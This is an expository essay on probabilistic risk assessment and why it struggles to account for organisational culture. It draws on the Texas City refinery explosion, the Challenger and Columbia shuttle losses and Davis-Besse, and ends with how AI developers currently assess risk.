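# Organisational culture, law and regulation in quantitative AI risk assessment

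## What do quantitative risk tools calculate, and what do accident investigations find?

Quantitative risk assessment estimates numerically how likely a harmful event is and how bad its consequences would be. Its most developed form is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which the nuclear industry also calls probabilistic safety assessment. Analysts list the ways an accident could happen and estimate the probability and consequences of each. Nuclear and aerospace engineers built the method in the mid-twentieth century, the chemical industry took it up, and researchers are now trying to adapt it to artificial intelligence, partly because of lawmakers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on leading AI developers to assess large-scale risks but largely leave the method open.

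Accident investigators start after something has gone wrong and use documents, interviews and wreckage to find out why. The causes they find often differ from those in risk calculations, which consist mostly of failure rates for equipment and error rates for operators. Investigators of large accidents tend to end up writing about budgets, training, unreported near misses and inspections that never took place.

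### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition of risk that most analysts still start from. A risk analysis, they held, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is that, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario gets one row in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, which they wrote as a set of triplets:

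R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand "risk is probability times consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of a single death both multiply out to one expected death, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one downwards. The resulting curve shows the chance of at least that much harm for every level of harm. Over forty years later, Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios, citing Kaplan and Garrick.

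Kaplan and Garrick defined probability as a degree of belief. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower. You can use the same scale for events that have never happened. Without this definition, nobody could put a number on a reactor meltdown. But the number depends on what the person assigning it knows. Kaplan and Garrick gave the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If you had asked him whether it was risky to reach in for his letters, he would have said of course not.

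Critics of early nuclear risk studies had objected that the studies left out scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but added that the same objection applies equally to every alternative to building reactors. They proposed adding a row labelled "other" to the table, with its own probability. They thought analysts always had one piece of evidence for setting that probability, which is that no "other" event has occurred yet, since analysts would already have listed any that had. Analysts now use the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty from causes or scenarios missing from the model. Garrick later wrote that incompleteness stands out above all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis.

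### Fault trees and event trees

To find the probabilities, analysts break an accident into smaller events that they can observe or estimate separately. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and work backwards step by step to the failures that would cause it. They join failures with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough. In an event tree, they start from a first event, such as a burst pipe, and work forwards, drawing two branches each time a safety system could work or fail.

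A small example shows both. Suppose a company runs an AI chat service, and the harm in question is that the service hands a user instructions for making a dangerous substance. Two safeguards stand in the way. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, and a separate program, the filter, checks each answer before the user sees it. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. In the fault tree, "harmful answer reaches the user" sits on top of an AND gate, with "model answers" and "filter misses it" underneath. The event tree starts from a harmful request and has three endings, which also happen to make a complete little table of triplets:

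| Scenario | Probability per harmful request | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 0.99 | None |
| Model answers, filter blocks the answer | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | None for the user |
| Model answers, filter misses it | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | Instructions reach the user |

So the answer is 1 in 10,000. (With an OR gate, where either failure alone did the damage, it would be 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001, or about 1 in 50.)

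Testers could estimate the model's failure rate by sending it 10,000 harmful requests and counting the ones it answers, about 100 in this example. They could test the filter on 10,000 harmful texts and count the ones it misses, also about 100. To calculate harm per year, they would also need the number of harmful requests, from usage records, and an estimate of how much damage one set of instructions does. That estimate is much harder to make and would probably come from expert judgement.

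There is one more input, and it's easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a number. The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model has failed)

and the analyst may write 1 in 100 for the last term only if the two failures are independent, so that knowing about one reveals nothing about the other. Neither test establishes this. Testers would have to run the filter on the very answers that slipped past the model, and after 10,000 requests they would have only about 100 of those, of which they should expect the filter to miss one. Showing directly that the combined rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence, would take roughly 30,000 requests without a single harmful answer getting through. Usually the analyst assumes independence, and if the safeguards share a cause of failure the true figure can be far worse than 1 in 10,000.

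According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its analysts broke reactor accidents into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The results included curves of the kind Kaplan and Garrick describe, showing the likelihood of an accident killing ten, a hundred or a thousand people. AI researchers now cite the study as a model, but caution that a reactor's failure modes are much easier to list in advance than those of a general-purpose AI system.

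### The Texas City refinery explosion

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 is one of the most thorough examples of what accident investigations find. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the accident and published its final report in March 2007. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), better known as the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker, reviewed safety culture and oversight at all five of BP's US refineries. BP set up the panel on the CSB's recommendation, and the panel's charter excluded the causes of the explosion from its review.

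In the CSB's reconstruction, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower that morning after a maintenance shutdown. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid in and let none out, contrary to the written procedure. The tower's level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control-room screen showed 7.9 feet. A separately wired back-up alarm did not sound, and the sight glass on the tower was too dirty to use. Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, the relief valves opened for six minutes, and the liquid rushed into a drum with an open vent stack, a 1950s design with no flare to burn off what came out. The liquid shot from the top of the stack, evaporated, and caught fire at about 1:20, most likely from an idling diesel pickup. Fifteen contractors died, all in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed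 as close as 121 feet from the drum. Another 180 people were injured.

Before the explosion, the Texas City refinery looked safe by the usual measure. US companies report a recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, and the refinery's rate was one-third of the industry average. In July 2004 the site's managers reported a "best ever" rate to BP's head of refining and marketing. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the site's 2003–2004 bonus plan, in which safety counted for 10 percent and cost for 50 percent.

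The injury rate counted falls, cuts and other injuries that mostly affect one worker at a time, and by that measure the Texas City refinery really had improved. The official US version of the rate leaves out deaths, of which the site had three in 2004 and 23 in the thirty years before the explosion. Engineers distinguish this kind of safety, called personal safety, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases. The Baker panel concluded that BP had treated personal safety as a sign of process safety at its US refineries and had drawn false confidence from it. There is unusually direct evidence that this mistake affected a decision. BP's vice president for refining safety said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving.

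### From the control room to the regulator

Both investigations attributed much of what went wrong to organisational factors, meaning features of how an organisation is run that affect safety, such as training, staffing, incentives, communication and who may stop work. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005) groups these factors under an organisation's culture, its structure and its processes, or how it carries out its work. They can affect equipment in mundane ways. In a 1999 incident the paper describes, a nuclear unit at full power briefly had none of its four emergency diesel generators available, because a switch at each one had been left in the wrong position.

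Safety culture, which people find the hardest part of this to define, means the shared values and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. The CSB took its definition from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which refers to the values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour behind an organisation's commitment to safety. The CSB also noted that James Reason and Andrew Hopkins, two well-known writers on safety culture, prefer to define culture by what people collectively do. That definition appeals to anyone who wants to measure or change culture, because an outsider can observe practices but not values.

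*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, offers a way to place these factors. It describes control over a hazardous activity as a hierarchy of government, regulators, the company, its management, its staff and the work itself. Laws, rules, budgets and instructions pass down through these levels, and reports of what is actually happening should pass back up. An accident can start at any level or in a break between two of them, and the CSB found problems at nearly every level.

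The level instrument misread, probably because technicians had calibrated it from an out-of-date data sheet that gave the wrong density for the liquid. They had no written procedures for testing the instruments involved. They often tested the drum's high-level alarm by pushing its float with a rod, which hid the defect that probably kept the alarm silent on the day of the accident. The maintenance system allowed workers to close jobs that nobody had done. The restart went ahead even though managers already knew that the level instrument, the sight glass and a pressure control valve were faulty.

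The staff were probably exhausted, having worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. BP had cut the central training department from 28 people to eight. A staffing assessment had recommended a second control-room operator for every start-up of this unit, but there was only one. Operators had also often departed from procedure in earlier start-ups. In the five years before the accident, the liquid had risen above the instrument's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and for over an hour in nearly half of them. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it.

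The refinery's own safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that people were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". It also warned that someone would likely be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. Consultants hired by the refinery in late 2004 to assess its safety culture surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112, and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery did little with the reports it did receive. Of eight serious releases from the vent system since 1994, three were never entered in any BP database, and only two led to a safety investigation. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only a third of the actions called for by its process safety investigations.

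After merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP set a target of cutting cash costs by 25 percent, although maintenance spending at the refinery had already fallen by 41 percent over a decade. In 2002 an internal BP analysis linked the poor state of the equipment to those reductions. Headquarters asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005, and the head of the refinery got less than half of it reversed. The CSB concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from executives had impaired process safety. The Baker panel agreed that BP had not always provided adequate resources, but it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from a safety project for budgetary reasons. The panel's uncertainty about intent is compatible with the CSB's finding about the effect of the cuts, and the effect is what matters for a risk estimate.

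The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main federal regulator of worker safety, focused its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. The low injury rate that reassured BP's executives would therefore also have made inspections less likely. Between 1995 and the explosion, federal OSHA carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspection at any oil refinery. The CSB compared this with Britain, where a team of specialists spent 80 to 150 days a year on each of nine refineries. OSHA had collected $77,860 in penalties from the Texas City refinery in the twenty years before the explosion. After the explosion, inspectors found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid $21 million.

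The law also had a gap. In 1990 Congress ordered new rules to prevent this kind of accident. The rule OSHA then wrote required companies to review the safety effects of changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, but it did not require them to review mergers, staff reductions or budget cuts.

### The scenario that left the list

In 1993, a hazard analysis team at the refinery listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling. A separate review of the relief system then cited the level instrument and its alarm as grounds for judging that overfilling was not a credible scenario. Because of that judgment, the refinery left the instruments off its list of critical equipment and gave them no priority in maintenance, even though the judgment depended on the instruments working.

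These reviews were qualitative, so Texas City is not an example of a PRA giving a wrong result. But it does undermine Kaplan and Garrick's assumption that an event missing from the list has not happened yet. In February 1994, operators at Texas City overfilled another tower in the same unit because another level instrument was faulty, and the analysts who updated the hazard study in 1998 did not address that incident. Unless an organisation records its incidents and reads the records, an event's absence from the list is not evidence that it has never happened.

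In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sorts such causes into three levels. The lowest is the "what", the events that directly produce the loss, here the overflow, the vapour cloud and the fire. The middle level is the "who" and "how", the conditions that allowed those events, such as a badly calibrated instrument or an operator who misses something. The highest is the "why", the systemic factors that let those conditions arise, such as complacency, production pressure, poor maintenance procedures and weak reporting. She thinks safety engineers have mostly built their tools for the lower two levels, and she proposes treating safety as a control problem, using a method (STPA) that assigns no probabilities.

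Her main claim about the highest level is that its causes recur. Events on the lowest level tend to be unique to one accident, while systemic factors turn up across a whole company or industry. Texas City is her own example, and she sat on the Baker panel, so it isn't an independent test of the claim, but BP's earlier history fits. In 2000 BP had three serious incidents at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. British investigators blamed, among other things, an overemphasis on short-term costs and a decentralised management that made it harder to learn from earlier incidents. In 2004 three BP engineers, one of them the process safety manager at Texas City, published the lessons, including the warning that injury figures are a poor guide to process safety.

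Leveson is less convincing on warning signs. She argues that counting leaks, a common indicator in the industry, would not have revealed the growing danger before the major process accidents of recent decades. But at Texas City the yearly count of leaks and spills rose from 399 to 607 between 2002 and 2004. That rise looks like a warning, although better record-keeping could also explain it.

The investigators did not estimate an accident rate. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses in process safety culture at all five refineries, but only one of them had an explosion on this scale, so a bad culture evidently does not determine whether or when an accident will happen. The CSB judged that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of its changes in staff, policy and organisation, but it did not estimate how much less likely. An analyst would need that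 estimate to correct a fault tree for the state of the organisation.

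## Why do the calculations leave out organisational culture?

Specialists mostly agree that the calculations leave out organisational culture. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, defends the method as a nuclear engineer with years of experience in it, but lists safety culture among the things it leaves out and may not include "for a very long time, if ever". Pence (2020), in *Theorizing and Quantifying Organizational and Social Factors in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, quotes guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on why such gaps arise. Either nobody has recognised an effect, or analysts recognise it but have not agreed how a PRA should treat it. The guidance gives organisational factors as an example of the second case.

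Both kinds of gap create completeness uncertainty, but they need different remedies. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row can hold scenarios that nobody thought of. A bad safety culture doesn't fit there because it raises the probabilities of scenarios already in the table. Ghosh and Apostolakis thought that nuclear risk assessments probably omit some organisational influences, and that it was unclear how much this changes the results.

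### Events and conditions

Culture is hard to include in a fault tree because the tree is made up of events that either happen or don't, while culture is a lasting condition that affects nearly all of them at once. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, traces the difficulty to the assumption that accidents are caused by chains of events, in which each event must happen for the next to follow. This makes it hard to include feedback, such as a run of successes that leaves managers less careful.

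In the 1970s, a safety analyst named Johnson tried to add management to fault trees with a technique called MORT (Management Oversight and Risk Tree). By Leveson's account, the result was a checklist of hundreds of questions for accident investigators. One question is whether top executives showed concern for safety through "vigorous, visible personal action". An investigator can answer that after an accident, but the answer is hard to turn into a probability. Leveson tried an early version of her three levels of causes on eight aerospace accidents. It helped her separate events from explanations of them, but helped little in deciding which conditions and causes to include.

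Still, an analyst can account for culture without giving it a separate box in the tree, by adjusting the probabilities in the existing boxes to reflect the state of the organisation. Analysts already make this kind of adjustment in one part of a PRA, human reliability analysis, where they adjust the probability of a human error for conditions such as stress and fatigue.

The chat service from the earlier example shows why it matters. Its model and its filter each fail 1 time in 100, and an analyst who assumes independence gets 1 in 10,000 for both. Suppose that the company runs well nine-tenths of the time, when each safeguard fails only 1 time in 200. For the other tenth the staff are overstretched, and each safeguard fails 5.5 times in 100. The average for each is still 1 in 100:

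0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.01

But even if the two failures are independent within each period, the probability of both is

0.9 × 0.005² + 0.1 × 0.055² = 0.000325

That is about three times the analyst's figure, and in the bad periods the risk is thirty times that figure. The two average failure rates are not enough to work this out.

Nuclear analysts allow for some of this dependence, mainly among identical parts such as a set of diesel generators. They typically leave out dependence between different kinds of parts, which Ghosh and Apostolakis find particularly troubling. In one event the two cite, there was strong evidence that a single organisational weakness, in how staff set priorities, had led to failures in both a start-up boiler and a steam release valve.

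Changes over time are harder to handle. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe a cycle in which people become vigilant after an incident, then slowly grow complacent, which may lead to another incident. An assessment that suits an organisation this year may therefore not suit it in three years. According to an industry report that Pence quotes, the main effect of an organisational change may not appear for two years. A company that cut its maintenance staff could record few failures during that time and conclude that the cut had done no harm.

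### Missing data and missing theory

Engineers can open a valve 1,000 times and count the failures, but they have no comparable count for decisions such as putting off a repair. Each decision is different, people disagree about which ones were mistakes, and the harm may come years later. Pence, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2014) reported in *Toward Monitoring Organizational Safety Indicators by Integrating Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the only organisation-level safety datasets were surveys of safety climate, which ask staff how they see safety at work.

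A risk assessment needs the chance of an event at a plant that has a given organisational weakness, but investigators report the percentage of events that involved such weaknesses. Pence and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency for the claim that human error causes 80 percent of significant events at nuclear plants, and that organisational weaknesses lie behind 70 percent of those. Multiplied together, these figures give 56 percent of all significant events. Calculating the chance of an event would also require counting the plants that had the same weakness and no event. Apostolakis noted that it's relatively easy to blame a bad safety culture after an accident, while indicators that would identify one beforehand remained elusive.

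The lack of counts can't fully explain the omission, though. Analysts already use expert judgement for rare events, and if a probability is a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick held, experts could state one for the effects of culture too. But they have no agreed account of which organisational trait changes which probability, or by how much.

Analysts have many organisational factors to choose from. Pence and colleagues found 124 theoretical models with organisational factors in one database kept by the Dutch national aerospace laboratory. A 1994 list that Pence describes has twenty factors under five headings, from culture to human resource administration. Such a list names the factors without explaining how they affect risk. Ghosh and Apostolakis mention a Swedish regulator's report which proposes that the same equipment will probably fail more often at a plant with a poor safety culture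 than at a normal one. This gives the direction of the effect, but an analyst also needs its size.

It can even be uncertain whether a cultural trait raises or lowers risk. Most people would take obedience to procedure as a sign of a good safety culture, and operators at Texas City had often departed from procedure. But *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's comparison of NASA's two space shuttle accidents, describes NASA staff who obeyed the hierarchy, the rules and the protocol, and were convinced that by doing so they had done everything possible for safety. A scoring scheme that rewarded rule-following would have given NASA credit for a habit that reinforced its mistake.

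### Who does the assessing

Pence and colleagues suggest that engineers' training may make them less likely to consider the organisation when they analyse how a system fails. This explanation isn't very convincing by itself, because nuclear safety specialists have written about organisational factors for decades, and the board that investigated the second shuttle accident added Vaughan to its staff.

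Their other point, that engineers and social scientists lack a common language, is stronger. An engineer who asks for an organisational factor wants a variable with a few possible states and a probability for each. Vaughan's history of NASA describes how people came to interpret damage to a rubber seal, and it contains no variable that an analyst could set to "high" or "low".

Assessors can also have conflicts of interest, which better research won't remove. Pence quotes Bier's 1999 warning that risk analysts will often work for the management they are evaluating. Pence and colleagues add that the regulator is also part of the system that needs assessing. Pence also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who says accident investigators usually start by assuming that an operator failed. They have an incentive to do this because blaming the design would expose the company to shutdowns and expensive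 refits, and blaming management would threaten the people in charge.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a useful test of how much position matters. In early 2002, staff found that boric acid had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel from the head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner to hold the pressure in some places. A few months earlier, the NRC had been preparing to order a shutdown by December 2001 for a full inspection, but the operator supplied more information and got a delay until February 2002.

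Ghosh and Apostolakis report that the operator and the NRC both examined the management afterwards. The operator's team named a weak focus on nuclear safety as a root cause and observed that senior-level bonuses rewarded production more than safety. The NRC would not allow a restart until the operator had shown that its organisation was adequate. So a company and its regulator can assess management from the inside, but here they did so thoroughly only after the damage had come to light, and outside the PRA.

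### The Challenger estimates

The organisation being assessed usually produces the risk estimate or supplies the information for it. A bad culture can therefore both raise the risk and lower the estimate.

This happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had blown past an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every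 day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

He also collected estimates for the rockets and engines:

| Who or what the estimate came from | Part | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer's count of earlier flights | Solid-fuel rocket | 121 in nearly 2,900, about 1 in 25 |
| The same record, allowing for early design errors | Solid-fuel rocket | About 1 in 50 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | Main engines | 1 or 2 in 100 |
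| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | Main engines | 1 in 300 |
| Feynman, counting only unknown problems | Main engines | At least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | Main engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | Main engines | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman calculated his own engine figure roughly from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his estimate amounts to at least one surprise in 500 engine flights.

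The estimates in the table don't divide neatly between realistic engineers and deluded managers, though people often tell the story that way. Rocketdyne's engineers, who had built the engine, gave an estimate over thirty times lower than Marshall's engineers did. The independent consultant, who presumably had the least at stake, gave the highest figure.

Later experience fits the engineers' end of the range. Apostolakis notes that NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by 2003. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 3 in 10. At 1 in 100,000 per flight, it would have been less than 1 in a million.

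Management's figure did not come from a PRA, however. A 1985 NASA safety study said that crewed flight relied on "engineering judgment" where uncrewed flight used numerical probabilities, and that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Apostolakis cites an early quantitative assessment that put the chance of losing the shuttle between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76, which was a little optimistic but far closer to the actual loss rate than management's figure. The case is therefore stronger evidence against unchecked estimates by an organisation with a stake in the result than against PRA.

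For PRA, the most worrying part of the appendix concerns failure data. Some of the engines' turbine blades cracked. The original rule, which matched the practice of US aviation regulators, required two test samples to run without failure for twice as long as the engine being certified, and those regulators counted a crack as a failure. NASA had found its earliest cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and it made that time the limit. This was called cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, NASA proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An analyst who copied those records accurately would have entered zero failures despite the cracks.

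### How NASA came to accept the warnings

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that she first suspected misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers". But she found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and had consistently followed it. She attributes the disaster to what she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually becomes normal to them.

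The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode at all. When some did, engineers made a fix and flights continued. The next flight often came back with less damage or none, so they thought they understood the problem. They dismissed the strangest cases as unlikely to recur and came to see the frequent ones as normal. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way through the ring's radius, and because a test ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, officials spoke of "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. He wrote that such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

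Two other features of NASA kept the belief in place. The first was that funding from Congress depended partly on meeting the schedule, so managers would stop flights for a clear danger but not to study an ambiguous one at length. The second was what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure obscures how serious a problem is without anyone hiding it. NASA reviewed every launch at four levels, but each level relied on the project teams for its information and analysis, so the reviews ended up ratifying the teams' judgment. The internal safety office depended on NASA for its money and authority and couldn't run tests that might challenge that judgment.

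The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and at lift-off it was 36°F. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Challenger commission found that NASA had required the contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. The engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA that the flight was unsafe, so under this rule the missing data counted in favour of launching.

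Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam struck its wing. The Columbia board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Less than a year and a half earlier, in September 2001, a NASA official had testified that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five". One accident can't disprove that claim, but the board found that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected performance had all returned by the time of the accident.

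A single culture score for the whole of NASA would have been wrong for the boosters, the shuttle's flight software or both. Feynman thought the checking of the software was of the highest quality. A separate group tested each release as a sceptical customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious.

To guard against biased estimates, Apostolakis says that nobody should use the results of a risk assessment in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it. Such peer review would probably have exposed the 1-in-100,000 figure quickly. It is less likely to reveal problems that the project's staff no longer regard as problems, since outside reviewers usually depend on those staff for information, as NASA's upper-level reviewers did.

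### Is culture already in the failure data?

Defenders of PRA can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that equipment failure rates come from real plants, so they already reflect how those plants are managed. If tired technicians assemble pumps badly, for example, the resulting failures raise the recorded rate. According to a 2002 report from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, quoted by Pence, most PRAs already include some organisational factors, explicitly or implicitly.

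If recorded failure rates already include the effects of bad culture, an analyst who adds a penalty for it may count the same failures twice. Suppose a pump fails 10 times in 1,000 starts, and poor maintenance causes four of those failures. The recorded rate already includes those four. If the analyst adds four more for poor maintenance, the estimate rises to 14, but the pump still fails only 10 times. To avoid this, the analyst has to split the recorded rate into an organisational part and the rest, as one of the methods that Ghosh and Apostolakis review does, and adjust only the organisational part.

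The defence works best for a single piece of equipment at a plant that has changed little, where staff report failures honestly and the estimate is based on the plant's own long record. In that case, adding a separate culture score could easily make the estimate worse.

It fails when those conditions don't hold. Pence points out that industry-wide averages can't show whether one plant is worse than the rest, and that past failures don't reflect a new maintenance policy or a reorganisation. At Texas City, where maintenance spending fell for a decade, the older records would have reflected better upkeep than the refinery had when it exploded. For human error, analysts set many of the organisational adjustments by their own judgement, with little guidance. New technology has hardly any record to use. The company with the chat service would have to start counting again with each new model, and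 testing the model before release would not measure how well the company will run the service afterwards.

Estimates of combined failures can be wrong even in a stable organisation. In the chat service example, both average failure rates already included the effect of the overstretched staff, but the combined estimate was still only a third of the true figure.

Leaving out culture can also make a PRA overestimate risk, because good organisations prevent accidents that the PRA predicts. Correcting for culture should therefore lower some estimates. Ghosh and Apostolakis describe a 1999 incident in which a nuclear plant lost all its essential and auxiliary service water because valves were set wrongly. Control-room staff noticed and directed workers to restore it. Apostolakis says that crews often improvise successfully during accidents and that risk assessments don't model this.

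### Numbers that inform a decision

Apostolakis's broader defence is that responsible decision-makers never rely on the results alone. They combine the results with older requirements, such as back-up equipment and wide safety margins, which remain largely in force. He calls this risk-informed, rather than risk-based, decision-making.

On this view, the point of an assessment is to learn how a system can fail and which failures matter most. For the shuttle's auxiliary power units, an older qualitative method had produced 313 scenarios and put 106 of them on a critical list. The quantitative assessment showed that 20 scenarios made up 99 percent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of the 20 weren't on the list. Another assessment, of an incinerator for chemical weapons at Tooele in Utah, showed that vapour could build up and ignite in an airlock, and engineers changed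 the design to vent it. Both assessments produced these findings without measuring culture. The older methods don't measure it either, so replacing calculation with them wouldn't account for culture.

This is a strong argument for doing the assessments, but it assumes that leaving out the organisation doesn't change the ranking much. That would be true if a bad culture raised the risk of every scenario by about the same factor. But poor maintenance should affect a scenario that depends on neglected pumps more than one that starts with an earthquake. If analysts can't rank risks properly without organisational factors, Ghosh and Apostolakis want a concerted effort to include them. If that proves nearly impossible, they want additional ways of setting priorities. The older requirements don't offer complete protection either, because the same organisation has to maintain the back-up equipment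 and respect the margins. With the turbine blades, NASA gradually reduced the margin while saying that it had not abandoned its criteria.

The defence also weakens as decisions come to rely more on the numbers. Apostolakis describes how an industry's safety experts first distrust risk assessment, then use it to find overlooked dangers, and later use it to relax requirements that seem to add little safety. US nuclear regulators reached the last stage in 1998, after about a quarter of a century. An assessment that leaves out the organisation does little harm if engineers use it to add a vent to an airlock, but it could do much more if a regulator relies on it to drop an inspection that was making up for bad management.

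### What specialists still dispute

Pence and Mohaghegh (2020), in *A Discourse on the Incorporation of Organizational Factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the debate, which they date back to the 1980s, under four questions. Pence's dissertation reprints the review with their verdicts:

| Question | Rival positions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| How much do organisational factors contribute to accidents? | Little; a fair amount, but behind many barriers; a great deal | More than a little, but the evidence doesn't settle how much |
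| How much does a risk assessment need to include them explicitly? | Not much, because the data already reflect them; a great deal | Explicit inclusion has value, but nobody has shown how much it changes the estimate |
| What theory would this take? | A simple list of factors; a full theory of how organisations behave | A full theory, though none is complete |
| What methods would it take? | None will work, because trees are static and organisations change; trees joined to other kinds of model | Joined models, but which kind is still open |

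The first question is unanswered because studies of past events don't rank organisational causes against others, such as design flaws and weak materials. A 2014 NRC study found no statistically significant link between safety climate surveys and rates of accidents and incidents, although surveys may be a poor measure of culture.

On the second question, they propose estimating the risk of one scenario twice, once with an ordinary PRA and once with a model that includes the organisation, and comparing the results. This would show how far apart the two estimates are, but not which is closer to the truth. To determine that, analysts would need a long accident record, which the most dangerous technologies don't have.

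Pence and Mohaghegh are not neutral, since Mohaghegh helped create one of the frameworks under review and both have worked on extending it. They admit that it needs more development. A bigger problem is that the questions they raise depend on one another. They argue that analysts need risk models that include organisational factors to find out how much those factors matter. To build those models, analysts need a sound theory, and to test the theory they would need data connecting organisations to accidents, which hardly anyone has collected. Pence and Mohaghegh suggest criteria from human reliability analysis for judging whether such a theory is valid, but when they wrote, nobody had applied these criteria to models of organisations in PRA.

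## What do current AI risk assessments count and leave out?

When researchers began to adapt nuclear risk methods to AI, nuclear specialists had been arguing about organisational factors since the 1980s. The AI tools also mostly leave out the organisation, but at different points and for different reasons. Some produce a test score, others a probability or a sum in dollars. Following each tool from its inputs to its result helps show where the company behind a model would fit.

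### Tests and thresholds

Leading AI developers rely mainly on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. They compare the results with thresholds chosen in advance. They publish these thresholds, and the precautions they will take when a model reaches one, in a frontier safety framework. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

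Current risk assessments use scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), findings from experts who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The only calculation is the comparison of these inputs with the threshold, which leads to a decision about safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

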